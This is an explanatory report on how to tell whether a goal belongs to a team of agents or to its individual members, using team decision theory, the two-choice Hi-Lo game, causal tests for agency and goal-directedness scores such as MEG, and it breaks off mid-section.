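# Whether a Goal Belongs to a Team or to Its Members: Causal and Behavioral Tests

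## Teams, members and the question of whose goal it is

When several decision-makers act in one environment, an observer who wants to explain or predict their behavior has to choose what to count as an agent. The observer can model each decision-maker separately, with its own goal, or model the group as a single decision-maker with a single goal. People do the latter when they talk about what a country wants or what strategy a company is pursuing. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that such statements are usually approximations but can still help with prediction. Here, a *member* is one decision-maker in a group, and the *team* is the group described as a single decision-maker. Choosing between the two models means choosing a *level of description*.

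Researchers often study cooperation between artificial agents using Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. A separate program controls each cook, and training rewards both programs with the same score. After enough practice, the pair runs the kitchen well, and the two programs behave as if they wanted a high score. That goal might belong only to the pair as a unit, only to the individual programs, or to both. It might also belong to neither, if the programs have merely learned a routine that happens to score well.

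### What depends on the answer

Suppose somebody swaps one of the cooks. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which introduced a harder version of the game where players see only part of what is going on, includes results for programs trained by self-play, that is, by practice with copies of themselves only. On one kitchen layout these programs averaged 154 points with the partner they had trained with. With a partner from a separate run of the same training procedure they averaged −55. The newcomer had learned from the same reward by the same method, so a conflict of interest cannot explain the loss. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, trace it to arbitrary conventions that each pair settles on during practice. An observer who had credited each program with a robust wish for a high score would have expected it to adjust to the new partner, and on average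 it did not. (The spread was wide, with a standard deviation of 124 points, so some new pairs must have managed much better than others.)

This dependence on one partner is avoidable. On the same layout, policies that the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote as code scored 138 with their own partner and 137 with one from a separate run. But Chirra and colleagues had asked the model for policies that would work with unfamiliar partners, so the comparison reflects differences in both ability and what the policies were designed to do.

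Whether a goal belongs to the team or to its members also matters when the reward changes. If the designers start rewarding a different dish, a pair of cooks with a team-level goal should switch to the new routine together, even if it earns a reward only when both change at once. Cooks with separate goals may get stuck in the old routine, because neither sees a gain in changing alone.

A team member that receives an outside offer can weigh it against the shared payoff only if it has a goal of its own, which a mere part of a team lacks. Groves, an economist who wrote on incentives in teams, observed that employees far down the hierarchy of a large organization may pursue objectives quite different from the organization's, particularly when its leaders cannot monitor them.

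Mistakes in either direction matter for AI safety. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals that can't be ascribed to any individual agent, in which case testing the agents one at a time would miss the problem. It also describes miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. An evaluator who infers a unified team from a common goal would miss this failure.

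### Policies, payoffs and two kinds of optimum

Economists worked out much of the vocabulary in the 1950s and 1960s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed beginning the scientific study of organizations with a particularly simple form he called a team. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes a team's members as having common interests and beliefs but controlling different decisions and acting on possibly different information. He places the theory of teams midway between the theories of individual decisions and games. A team's members agree about what is worth having, so their difficulty is that none of them sees or controls everything.

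A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, and a *joint policy* is the set of all the members' policies. *Team Decision Theory*, by Mahajan and Yüksel, gives an example with two members and three states of the world, which have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first member observes only whether the state is 1, and the second observes only whether it is 3. The first chooses up or down, the second chooses left or right, and their shared loss depends on the state and both choices. In the best joint policy, the first member chooses up in state 1 and down otherwise, while the second chooses left in state 3 and right otherwise. The pair then loses 1 in state 2 and nothing in the other states, for an expected loss of 0.3, which is as low as a planner who always knew the state could achieve.

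A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number representing how much an observer thinks an agent wants it. A *shared reward* is one training signal or payoff that every member receives identically. Because the utility function is a hypothesis about the agent, it may not match the reward that somebody chose when setting up the training or the game.

An agent's *best response* is the policy that gives it the highest expected utility while all other policies stay fixed. Now write J(π) for the expected shared reward of a joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ). The joint policy is a *person-by-person optimum* if no member can improve it alone, so that for every member i and every alternative policy β open to that member

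J(π₁, …, πᵢ, …, πₙ) ≥ J(π₁, …, β, …, πₙ).

A joint policy π is a *team optimum* if J(π) ≥ J(π′) for every joint policy π′. Mahajan and Yüksel work with losses, which reverses the inequalities. A person-by-person optimum is a Nash equilibrium of a game with a shared reward, meaning that each member's policy is a best response to the others' policies. Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, because the team condition covers changes by a single member, but the converse can fail.

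Radner found conditions under which a person-by-person optimum is also optimal for the team. As Mahajan and Yüksel summarize his 1962 result and a later extension, this holds if no member's action affects what another member observes and if the loss is a smooth, convex function of the actions. If a better joint policy existed, convexity would make the loss start to fall as soon as the members moved along the straight line towards it. Because the loss is smooth, its slope along that line is the sum of the slopes for each member's separate change. Those separate slopes are all zero at a person-by-person optimum, so the loss cannot start to fall, and no better joint policy exists.

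If the loss is convex but not smooth, a person-by-person optimum may not be a team optimum. Suppose two members each pick a number between 0 and 1, x and y, and the loss is 2|x − y| − x − y. At (0, 0) the loss is 0. If one member alone moves up to t, the loss rises to t, but if both move to 1, it falls to −2. Every point where x equals y is a person-by-person optimum, but only (1, 1) is a team optimum.

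### The two-choice game

The same gap appears in a much simpler game, which Jørgensen and colleagues use to compare a model of two members with a model of one team. Each member picks 0 or 1 without seeing the other's pick, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Member 2 picks 0 | Member 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 picks 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 1 picks 1 | 0 | 2 |

The payoff is 1 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), and in both cases a member who switches alone reduces it to 0. Both outcomes are therefore person-by-person optima, but only (1, 1) is the team optimum. The mismatched outcomes are neither, because either member could raise the payoff by switching to match the other. So a model with two best-responding members allows both (0, 0) and (1, 1), while a model with one decision-maker who picks both numbers allows only (1, 1).

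If the members may randomize, picking 1 with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2pq. This adds a third person-by-person optimum, at p = q = 1/3, with an expected payoff of only 2/3. A pair can also get stuck at (0, 0), because even if both members raise their probabilities together, the expected payoff first drops from 1 to 2/3 and exceeds 1 only after both probabilities pass 2/3. Radner's theorem does not apply, since a payoff that falls and then rises violates his condition. If the members cannot randomize, the only person-by-person optima are the two matching outcomes.

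Game theorists call this structure the Hi-Lo game. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain why standard theory cannot recommend the better outcome. A player has reason to pick 1 only if her partner is likely to pick 1, and the partner is in the same position. The problem remains even if the players care about each other. If a player puts weight λ on her own payoff and 1 − λ on her partner's, the table does not change, because the two payoffs are equal in every cell. On their account, the result changes if each player asks "What do we want?" instead of "What do I want?" and then does her part in the best joint choice.

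Gold and Colman report that virtually all people pick the better option in experiments. This does not by itself show that they have a team-level goal. A player who assumed the partner was equally likely to pick either option would expect ½ × 2 = 1 from picking 1 and ½ × 1 = ½ from picking 0, and would pick 1 without thinking about a team. Gold and Colman reject this argument for ideally rational players, because each would foresee the other's reasoning and no longer assume the two options were equally likely. Their objection is weaker for simpler agents, which may well treat a partner as part of the environment. For these agents, picking 1 is the best response whenever the chance that the partner picks 1 is above one third.

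Suppose a pair in this game is at (1, 1) and an outsider promises member 1 a private bonus of 2.5 for picking 0, whatever member 2 does. If member 1 counts the bonus on the same scale as the shared payoff, picking 0 brings 2.5 and picking 1 brings 2, so member 1 switches. Member 2 then does best by also picking 0, and the pair ends at (0, 0) with a shared payoff of 1. With a bonus of only 1.5, member 1 would keep picking 1.

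### Diagrams, interventions and mechanisms

Several tests for goals use ideas from the study of causation. A *causal diagram* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. An *intervention* sets part of a system from outside to see what else changes. A *mechanism* is the rule by which a variable depends on its causes. For a decision, this rule is the policy.

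*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse heads left or right, but because the floor is icy, the mouse slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The diagram has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left.

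An experimenter can intervene in two ways. She can move the cheese once, after the mouse has learned its habits, without any sign of the change. The mouse will then head right as usual. Or she can change the rule for placing the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. Heading left now succeeds with probability 0.70. If the mouse changes its policy, that policy depended on where the cheese tends to be, which is good evidence that the mouse was after the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

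The definition separates having a goal from producing a good result. A rock of the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. Thermostats are a harder case. If somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

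They treat most trained programs the same way. Once training ends and the program's parameters are fixed, the policy no longer responds to a change in what its actions do, although a new round of training would. So the Overcooked pair raises two questions, one about the finished pair in its kitchen and one about the pair together with its training. An answer to the second may tell us only that somebody made the pair for a purpose.

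Having a goal is also different from being good at achieving it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal when doing so helps predict behavior. They compare behavior with models of an agent at every level of competence, to avoid assuming that only perfect performers have goals. A mouse that walks towards visible cheese eight times out of ten can then count as pursuing it, though less reliably than a mouse that never errs. A team's low score is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks a goal. Two members who settle at (0, 0) earn half of what they could, but each may still be choosing as well as possible given what the other does.

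### Four hypotheses

A goal may belong to the members only, to the team only, to both, or to neither. Each possibility has a simple version in the two-choice game, with the pair starting at (1, 1). Two interventions distinguish these versions. In one, the experimenter swaps the payoffs, so that two 0s pay 2 and two 1s pay 1, and makes the change known. In the other, she leaves the payoffs alone, holds member 1 at 0, and lets only member 2 find out.

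| Hypothesis | A pair that fits it | After the payoff swap | With member 1 held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | Each member best-responds to the other's current choice | Stays at (1, 1), since a lone switch would pay 0 | Member 2 switches to 0 |
| Team only | A planner sets both choices and the members carry them out | Moves to (0, 0) | Member 2 stays at 1, since the planner does not know |
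| Both | Each member best-responds, and the pair always finds the highest shared payoff | Moves to (0, 0) | Member 2 switches to 0 |
| Neither | Two devices that always output 1 | Stays at (1, 1) | Member 2 stays at 1 |

Before any intervention, the four pairs look alike, and each earns 2 every time. Real agents will be harder to classify, because members who experiment or can talk to each other may also move to (0, 0) after the swap. A move there is therefore evidence of a team-level goal, but not proof.

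## Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behavior

An observer could tell the four kinds of pair apart by swapping the payoffs or holding one member in place, but often she can only watch. She can still ask whether knowing a goal would have helped her predict what she saw. This idea comes from the philosophy of mind, and several researchers have since quantified it.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance with the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent can predict the computer's next move in three ways. She can work through the program's instructions, assuming that the machine runs as designed (the design stance). She can use the laws of nature to calculate what the hardware will do from its current state (the physical stance). Or she can assume that the computer has the goal of winning and certain information about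 the board, work out the best move for such a player, and expect that move (the *intentional stance*). By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict in the first two ways, so an opponent had to rely on the third.

On this account, it does not matter whether the computer really has desires. Dennett calls the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when reprogramming it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

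A group can have a goal if treating it as one reasoner predicts what it does, since nothing in the argument requires a single body or brain. Ascribing a goal to the team does not rule out ascribing goals to its members, because both descriptions may predict well. Wang, Graf and Werner, in *An Operational Definition of Institutional Beliefs*, borrow the philosopher Tollefsen's example of a navy enforcing a blockade. Someone who has read the navy's rules of engagement can predict that it will fire on ships it believes to be hostile. Wang and colleagues argue that studying the commanders individually would predict less, because procedures and wider strategy limit what each commander can decide.

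They also set a demanding condition, that the group-level description must improve on the predictions the observer could already make. If an observer who knew every commander's goals and orders could already predict each shot, attributing a goal to the navy as a whole would add nothing. The observer needs a score to determine which description predicts better and by how much, because the example alone cannot show this.

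### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a Bayesian version of the comparison. It describes a system either as a *device*, by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, by a goal that its outputs serve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal of winning takes a few words to state, while the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

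To turn this into a probability, Orseau and colleagues start with even odds. They then compute how probable the observed actions were under a weighted average of many device rules (M_device) and under a weighted average of many goals (M_agent). By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device rule could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead. An agent had one balloon as its goal and took a best step towards it, except for occasional errors. The table gives the surprise of each path under both descriptions. Surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability and is measured in *nats*. One nat less surprise means that the path was about 2.7 times as probable.

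| Path of the triangle | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The detour to the blue balloon still counts as agent-like, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device rule explained the path even less well. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description predicted this path worse than the device description did (a surprise of 92.1 against 64.5). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description's surprise fell to 30.3, making it the better of the two. The result therefore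 depends on which goals the observer considers.

Kenton and colleagues find two faults in this approach. First, when a system has very few possible behaviors, such as a single binary choice, its policy already has a very short description, which a goal cannot shorten. Second, the comparison uses only what the system actually does, so an accidentally optimal object, like the rock that happens to fit the pipe, may count as an agent.

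The two-choice game shows the first fault. The calculation below is this report's own, and it applies the formulas of Orseau and colleagues with the simplest possible device, one that ignores its inputs. Suppose a member and its partner have both picked 1 in each of T rounds. The device description gives the member's record a probability of 1/(T + 1), and so does the agent description with the shared payoff as the goal. The probability that the member is an agent therefore stays at one half however long the observer watches. The same happens if both members always pick 0, since 0 is then the best response.

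With four options instead of two, the comparison starts to work. The probability that the team is an agent pursuing the shared payoff is 0.96 after ten rounds at (1, 1) and 0.0004 after ten rounds at (0, 0). The second fault remains, because two devices that always output 1 would also give the team a probability of 0.96.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better an observer can predict the behavior by assuming the goal than by treating every option as equally likely. Computing the score requires knowing what behavior the observer would expect given the goal.

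A utility function alone does not settle this for imperfect agents, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. For each level they choose the policy with the most entropy, meaning the most random one that still earns exactly that much. Such a policy is as good at the goal as the level requires and has no other habits. Together these policies form a set, Π_U, with one member for each level of competence in the simple cases. MEG uses whichever policy in the set best predicts what the agent did:

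MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | O) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the observed policy, and the maximum is over all model policies π* in Π_U. The sum is over the decisions D, O is what the agent observes before each decision, and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

For a single decision, the policies in Π_U have a convenient form. If Q(d, o) is the expected utility of option d after observation o, then

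π_β(d | o) = exp(β·Q(d, o)) / Σ exp(β·Q(d′, o)),

where the sum runs over all options d′. Such a policy is called soft-optimal, and β is its *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 it chooses at random. As β grows, it increasingly favors the better options, and in the limit it picks only the best. A negative β favors the worse ones.

The same form holds for a series of decisions where the agent always sees the current state. Q must then include the value of later choices, so it is calculated backwards from the last decision. Fitting β is easy because the slope of the predictive score with respect to β is the agent's average utility minus the model policy's average utility. The best-fitting β makes the two equal.

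In the mouse example, cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and heads towards it 80 percent of the time. Let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A soft-optimal policy with β = log 2 goes towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. An observer who watches the 80-percent mouse for 20 moves will typically have evidence of about 47 to 1 for the soft-optimal model over random movement.

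MEG is never negative, since random choice is in Π_U. Its upper limit is the sum of log n over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one. Larger problems allow higher scores because they give more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. An agent that cannot affect the utility always scores zero.

Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. This matters because the size of a utility unit is arbitrary. MacDermott and colleagues show that if one fixes β at 1 instead of fitting it, doubling all the utilities makes the same mouse look more strongly directed at the cheese.

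Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any behavior is a best response for an agent with a constant utility function, under which every outcome is equally good. Ascribing this goal to an agent therefore never conflicts with its behavior, but doesn't help predict it. MEG gives the goal a score of zero, since every policy earns the same utility and the most random one is the uniform policy.

If the observer does not know the goal, she can compute MEG for every utility function in a class and keep the highest score. The class may consist of all utility functions of a chosen variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function by a neural network and adjust its weights together with β. This search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

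Suppose an agent's decisions can affect a distant variable only through a nearer one. If the observer allows any utility function of each variable, the agent provably scores at least as high for the nearer variable as for the distant one. An observer who suspects the agent has a goal for next week can therefore look for evidence of it in what the agent brings about tomorrow.

### Two experiments in CliffWorld

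MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square above where its action would have taken it. The agent receives a reward of +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

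In the first experiment, the agent chose at random with probability ε, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and otherwise followed the optimal policy. With the environment's own reward as the goal, the score dropped from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.2 at ε = 0.5, and to almost zero at higher values. With an unknown utility function, it dropped from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to four. The known-goal score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising to 18.9. Doing well at a task is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it when many policies do well. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32 and 35 because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the policy looked strongly directed at a narrower goal than the one the environment rewarded.

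Two details of these results call for caution. First, with a single goal square, the known-goal score of 37.8 is higher than the unknown-goal score of 34.3, although a complete search over utility functions should do at least as well as the true one. The search probably stopped before finding the best function. Second, a little noise lowers the score sharply. An optimal policy scores 37.8 on the original task, but one that acts at random a tenth of the time scores 2.4, probably because a random move next to a cliff can lose a lot of reward. A soft-optimal policy avoids the most harmful mistakes first, so it can match the agent's low reward only with a low β, and it then predicts the agent's good moves badly. An agent can thus pursue a goal most of the time and still score low if its errors differ from the kind the model predicts.

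### The two-choice game at both levels

MacDermott and colleagues do not apply MEG to teams, so the calculation for the two-choice game is this report's own. Jørgensen and colleagues note that none of the earlier formal work on individual agents considers collective ones. At the member level, each member chooses between two options, and its partner's policy counts as part of the environment. At the team level, a single decision-maker chooses among four options. The goal at both levels is the shared payoff.

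| What the pair does | Average payoff | Score of each member | Score of the team | Team's best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 1) | 2 | 0.693 | 1.386 | ∞ |
| Always (0, 0) | 1 | 0.693 | 0.044 | 0.347 |
| Always (0, 1) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −∞ |
| Each picks 1 with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.125 |

At (1, 1) every score is at its maximum. Each member makes the only best response and scores log 2 = 0.693. The team makes the only best choice out of four and scores log 4 = 1.386, the sum of the two member scores. An observer who sees only a successful pair has no reason to prefer the team level to the member level, or the reverse.

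At (0, 0) each member again plays its only best response, so the member scores do not change, but the team's score falls almost to zero. With β as the rationality parameter, a soft-optimal team picks (0, 0) with probability e^β / (e^2β + e^β + 2). This probability is largest when e^β = √2, or β = 0.347, where the model team earns 1 on average, as the real pair does. At that value the model team picks (0, 0) 26.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess, and picks (1, 1) 36.9 percent of the time. The team's score is log(0.261/0.25) = 0.044, so assuming that the team as a whole wants a high payoff barely helps an observer predict what the pair does.

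The team and member levels can therefore be told apart when the members are in a poor equilibrium, but not when they succeed. This fits the causal picture of two members who have each adapted to the other but cannot coordinate a change. However, the member scores have an advantage because each is computed with the partner's policy given, and that policy is half of what the observer wants to predict.

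A fairer test would have both observers predict the pair's choice from the payoffs alone. Members who best-respond without randomizing could end up at either matching outcome, so a member-level observer might give each a probability of one half. She then gains log 2 = 0.693 over chance whichever one occurs. The team-level observer gains 1.386 if the pair is at (1, 1) but only 0.044 if it is at (0, 0). Under this test, the team-level observer scores higher even when the pair succeeds, but only because the member-level model doesn't specify which equilibrium the pair will reach.

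Noise reduces the team's score by a larger percentage than it reduces the members' scores. If each member independently picks 1 with probability 0.8, each scores 0.193, or 28 percent of the maximum, while the team scores 0.225, or 16 percent of its maximum. The team's percentage is lower because nearly a third of the pair's choices are mismatches. These are the worst outcomes for a team, so a single decision-maker who usually found the best option would seldom choose them.

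In the randomized equilibrium, shown in the last row of the table, both members score zero even though each is playing a best response. This is because a member whose partner picks 1 a third of the time earns 2/3 whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar problem with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. The mouse scores zero for wanting cheese, but any other behavior in that grid would also score zero. Since such situations provide no evidence about the goal, a zero in them does not show that the goal is absent.

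### Failures, chosen variables and unfamiliar situations

At (0, 1) neither member is playing a best response, yet each scores the full 0.693, and the team also scores 0.693. MEG gives a high score to any policy that a goal predicts well, including one that reliably does the worst possible thing. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest a signed version, which is negative when the agent earns less than random choice would. Random choice earns 0.75 in the two-choice game, so the team's score at (0, 1) becomes −0.693, while its score at (0, 0) stays positive. The signed version is better for deciding whose goal it is, because without the sign, a pair that never coordinates looks more like a team than a pair that coordinates on the lesser payoff.

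*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a later measure that includes the sign. It compares an agent's performance on a task with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities. The score is 1 if the agent does as well as its capabilities allow, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse than chance. On a linear scale, a pair that is capable of (1, 1) but is at (0, 0) gets 0.2 as a team, while each member gets 1. The gap between the team's and members' scores therefore does not depend on MEG's formula. However, the team's score depends on a judgment about what the pair is capable of. If the members cannot communicate or practice together, one could argue that (1, 1) is beyond them, which would raise the team's score.

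The choice of variables matters even more. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, with a suitable utility function, any deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. For a team, a similar problem arises even when utility depends only on the shared payoff. If the observer allows any utility function of that payoff instead of assuming that more is better, a pair at (0, 0) scores the full 1.386 as a team that wants a payoff of exactly 1. The low team score of 0.044 is therefore evidence against the goal of a higher shared payoff, but not against other team goals. Rajcic and Søgaard make the general point with the mouse, which may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or simply not to be hungry. They see no general way to tell such goals apart by behavior.

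The score also depends on how the observer divides up the decisions. The team-level calculation treats the two picks as one choice among four. If the observer instead gives the team two separate decisions, neither of which can depend on the other, the score at (1, 1) is still 1.386, but the score at (0, 0) rises from 0.044 to 0.311. In the best-fitting model for (0, 0), each pick is then 1 with probability 0.416. The score is still much higher at (1, 1) than at (0, 0), but there is no special reason to prefer 0.044 to 0.311.

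Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this type of score can handle several agents. In their "Two Mice" example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each decides where to move while watching the other's decision. A diagram of these decisions contains a loop, so the usual calculation, which follows causes forward, fails. Even if one mouse moves first, the second may have to judge whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle some such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Scoring the two-choice game avoids the loop by holding the partner's policy fixed or by merging the members into one agent. Both methods are reasonable for a pair that has settled into a habit, but much less so for members still reacting to each other.

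Computation is a problem even for one agent, so Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a method that needs less of it. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a randomly drawn reward function than from drawing a policy at random, and they train a classifier to estimate this ratio. As a looser proxy for language models, they fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal on either every token or just a few. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of model by their internal activations, even on a second set of problems. It is unclear whether this difference in training has much to do with having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned.

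The small-choice problem also makes Xu and Rivera's ratio uninformative in the two-choice game. If the rewards for the four outcomes are random, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so optimizing yields (0, 0) or (1, 1) exactly as often as guessing does. The ratio is therefore 1 for every outcome.

MEG also depends on which situations the observer sees the agent in. MacDermott and colleagues note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different surroundings. This weakness is severe at (1, 1), where all four kinds of pair get identical scores, even the two devices. More varied situations would help. The scores, again calculated here, differ if the payoffs are swapped half the time and the pair can see when, or if member 1 is stuck at 0 half the time and only member 2 can see it.

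| Kind of pair | Team's score with the payoffs swapped half the time | Member 2's score with member 1 stuck at 0 half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the members only | 0.395 | 0.693 |
| Goal in the team only | 1.386 | 0.051 |
| Goal in both | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Goal in neither | 0.395 | 0.051 |

The devices now score far below the maximum in both columns, but above zero, because always picking 1 is still right half the time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their score with deliberate changes like this one, which would bring it closer to the adaptation test Kenton and colleagues use to define an agent.

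## Finding agents by changing what their actions do

Changing the game can distinguish pairs that look alike at (1, 1). Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change in their test, which counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently.

One of their examples is a firm that sets a price. Suppose the firm has no costs and sells 10 − p units at a price of p. Its revenue, p(10 − p), is highest at a price of 5. If customers become more sensitive to price and sales fall to 10 − 2p, the best price falls to 2.5. The rock in the pipe would not adjust to such a change, but a firm that learns of it and cuts its price was probably charging 5 for the sake of revenue.

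A firm is a group of people, but that isn't a problem here because the example has only one decision, the price, and it doesn't matter who in the firm makes it. This becomes a problem when the experimenter measures several decisions and wants to know how many agents made them.

### Mechanized causal graphs

The diagram of the mouse on the icy floor has three ordinary variables (direction, position and cheese). Kenton and colleagues add a variable for each one's mechanism: the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping, and the rule for placing the cheese. In this *mechanized causal graph*, arrows can also run between mechanisms. An arrow from the cheese rule to the policy means the mouse would adopt a different policy if the cheese rule changed and all else stayed fixed. Arrows between mechanisms can form a loop, as they do when two players adapt to each other.

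The graph distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A *pre-policy* intervention changes a mechanism before the agents settle on their policies, and they know about the change. A *post-policy* intervention sets an ordinary variable afterwards, when they can no longer change their policies in response. For example, changing the rule for placing the cheese is pre-policy, while moving the cheese once without warning is post-policy.

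The mouse adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese. If it slips three times out of four, heading left gives it the best chance of ending up on the right. It wants to be on the right only to get the cheese, which the experimenter can show by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to react to the ice, so the arrow from the ice to the mouse's behavior disappears.

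An arrow that survives this kind of cut is called *terminal*. More exactly, an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after W has lost its effects on all other variables.
- The response stops once V has lost its own effects on all other variables.

The first condition identifies what an agent wants for its own sake. The second ensures that V adapts because of its consequences. In the mouse's graph, only the arrow from the cheese rule to the policy is terminal.

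### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows with a *leave-one-out* procedure. The experimenter takes two variables, holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. If it responds under any setting of the others, she draws an arrow from the first to the second. She repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, and then makes the cuts that identify the terminal arrows.

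The work required may grow exponentially with the number of variables, because for each pair of variables the experimenter may have to try every setting of the others. When asked about Kenton and colleagues' paper, Kenton guessed that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, which is how the number of pairs grows.

A second procedure turns the result into a list of agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows, directly or through a chain, get the same color, and each color represents one agent.

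Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the two procedures together recover the true diagram, including its decisions, utilities and agents. In the appendix, they add a sixth assumption, about the equations that govern the mechanisms.

| Assumption | Status in the two-choice game with two best-responding members |
|---|---|
| Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and includes at least one of each | Fails, because the shared payoff connects the members |
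| After any change of mechanisms, every agent plays a best response in every situation | Holds |
| An agent that is indifferent between policies always chooses the same one | Needed when the partner picks 1 with probability 1/3 |
| Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions | Holds if the payoff rule does not itself adapt |
| The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its causes | Easy in a simulation, hard in an organization |
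| The equations have exactly one solution, with or without interventions | Fails, because both matching outcomes are equilibria |

The last failure does little harm to the search for arrows, because the experimenter tests one member's policy while holding the other's fixed, and a best response to a fixed policy is unique apart from ties. But it does mean she can't predict from the finished graph which equilibrium the pair will reach.

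The first failure is more serious. Kenton and colleagues justify the assumption by considering a single agent whose decisions fall into disconnected groups. The agent could reason about each group separately, and no experiment could show that one agent had made all the decisions. A team with a shared reward has the opposite problem because its members' decisions are connected even though different agents may have made them.

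### The two-choice game as one agent

To apply the procedure to the two-choice game, we start with the ordinary variables, which are the two picks and the payoff. Each pick has an arrow to the payoff. If we then hold member 2's pick at 1 and change the payoff for (0, 1) from 0 to 3, member 1 switches from 1 to 0, because picking 0 now earns 3 while picking 1 earns 2. This gives an arrow from the payoff rule to member 1's policy.

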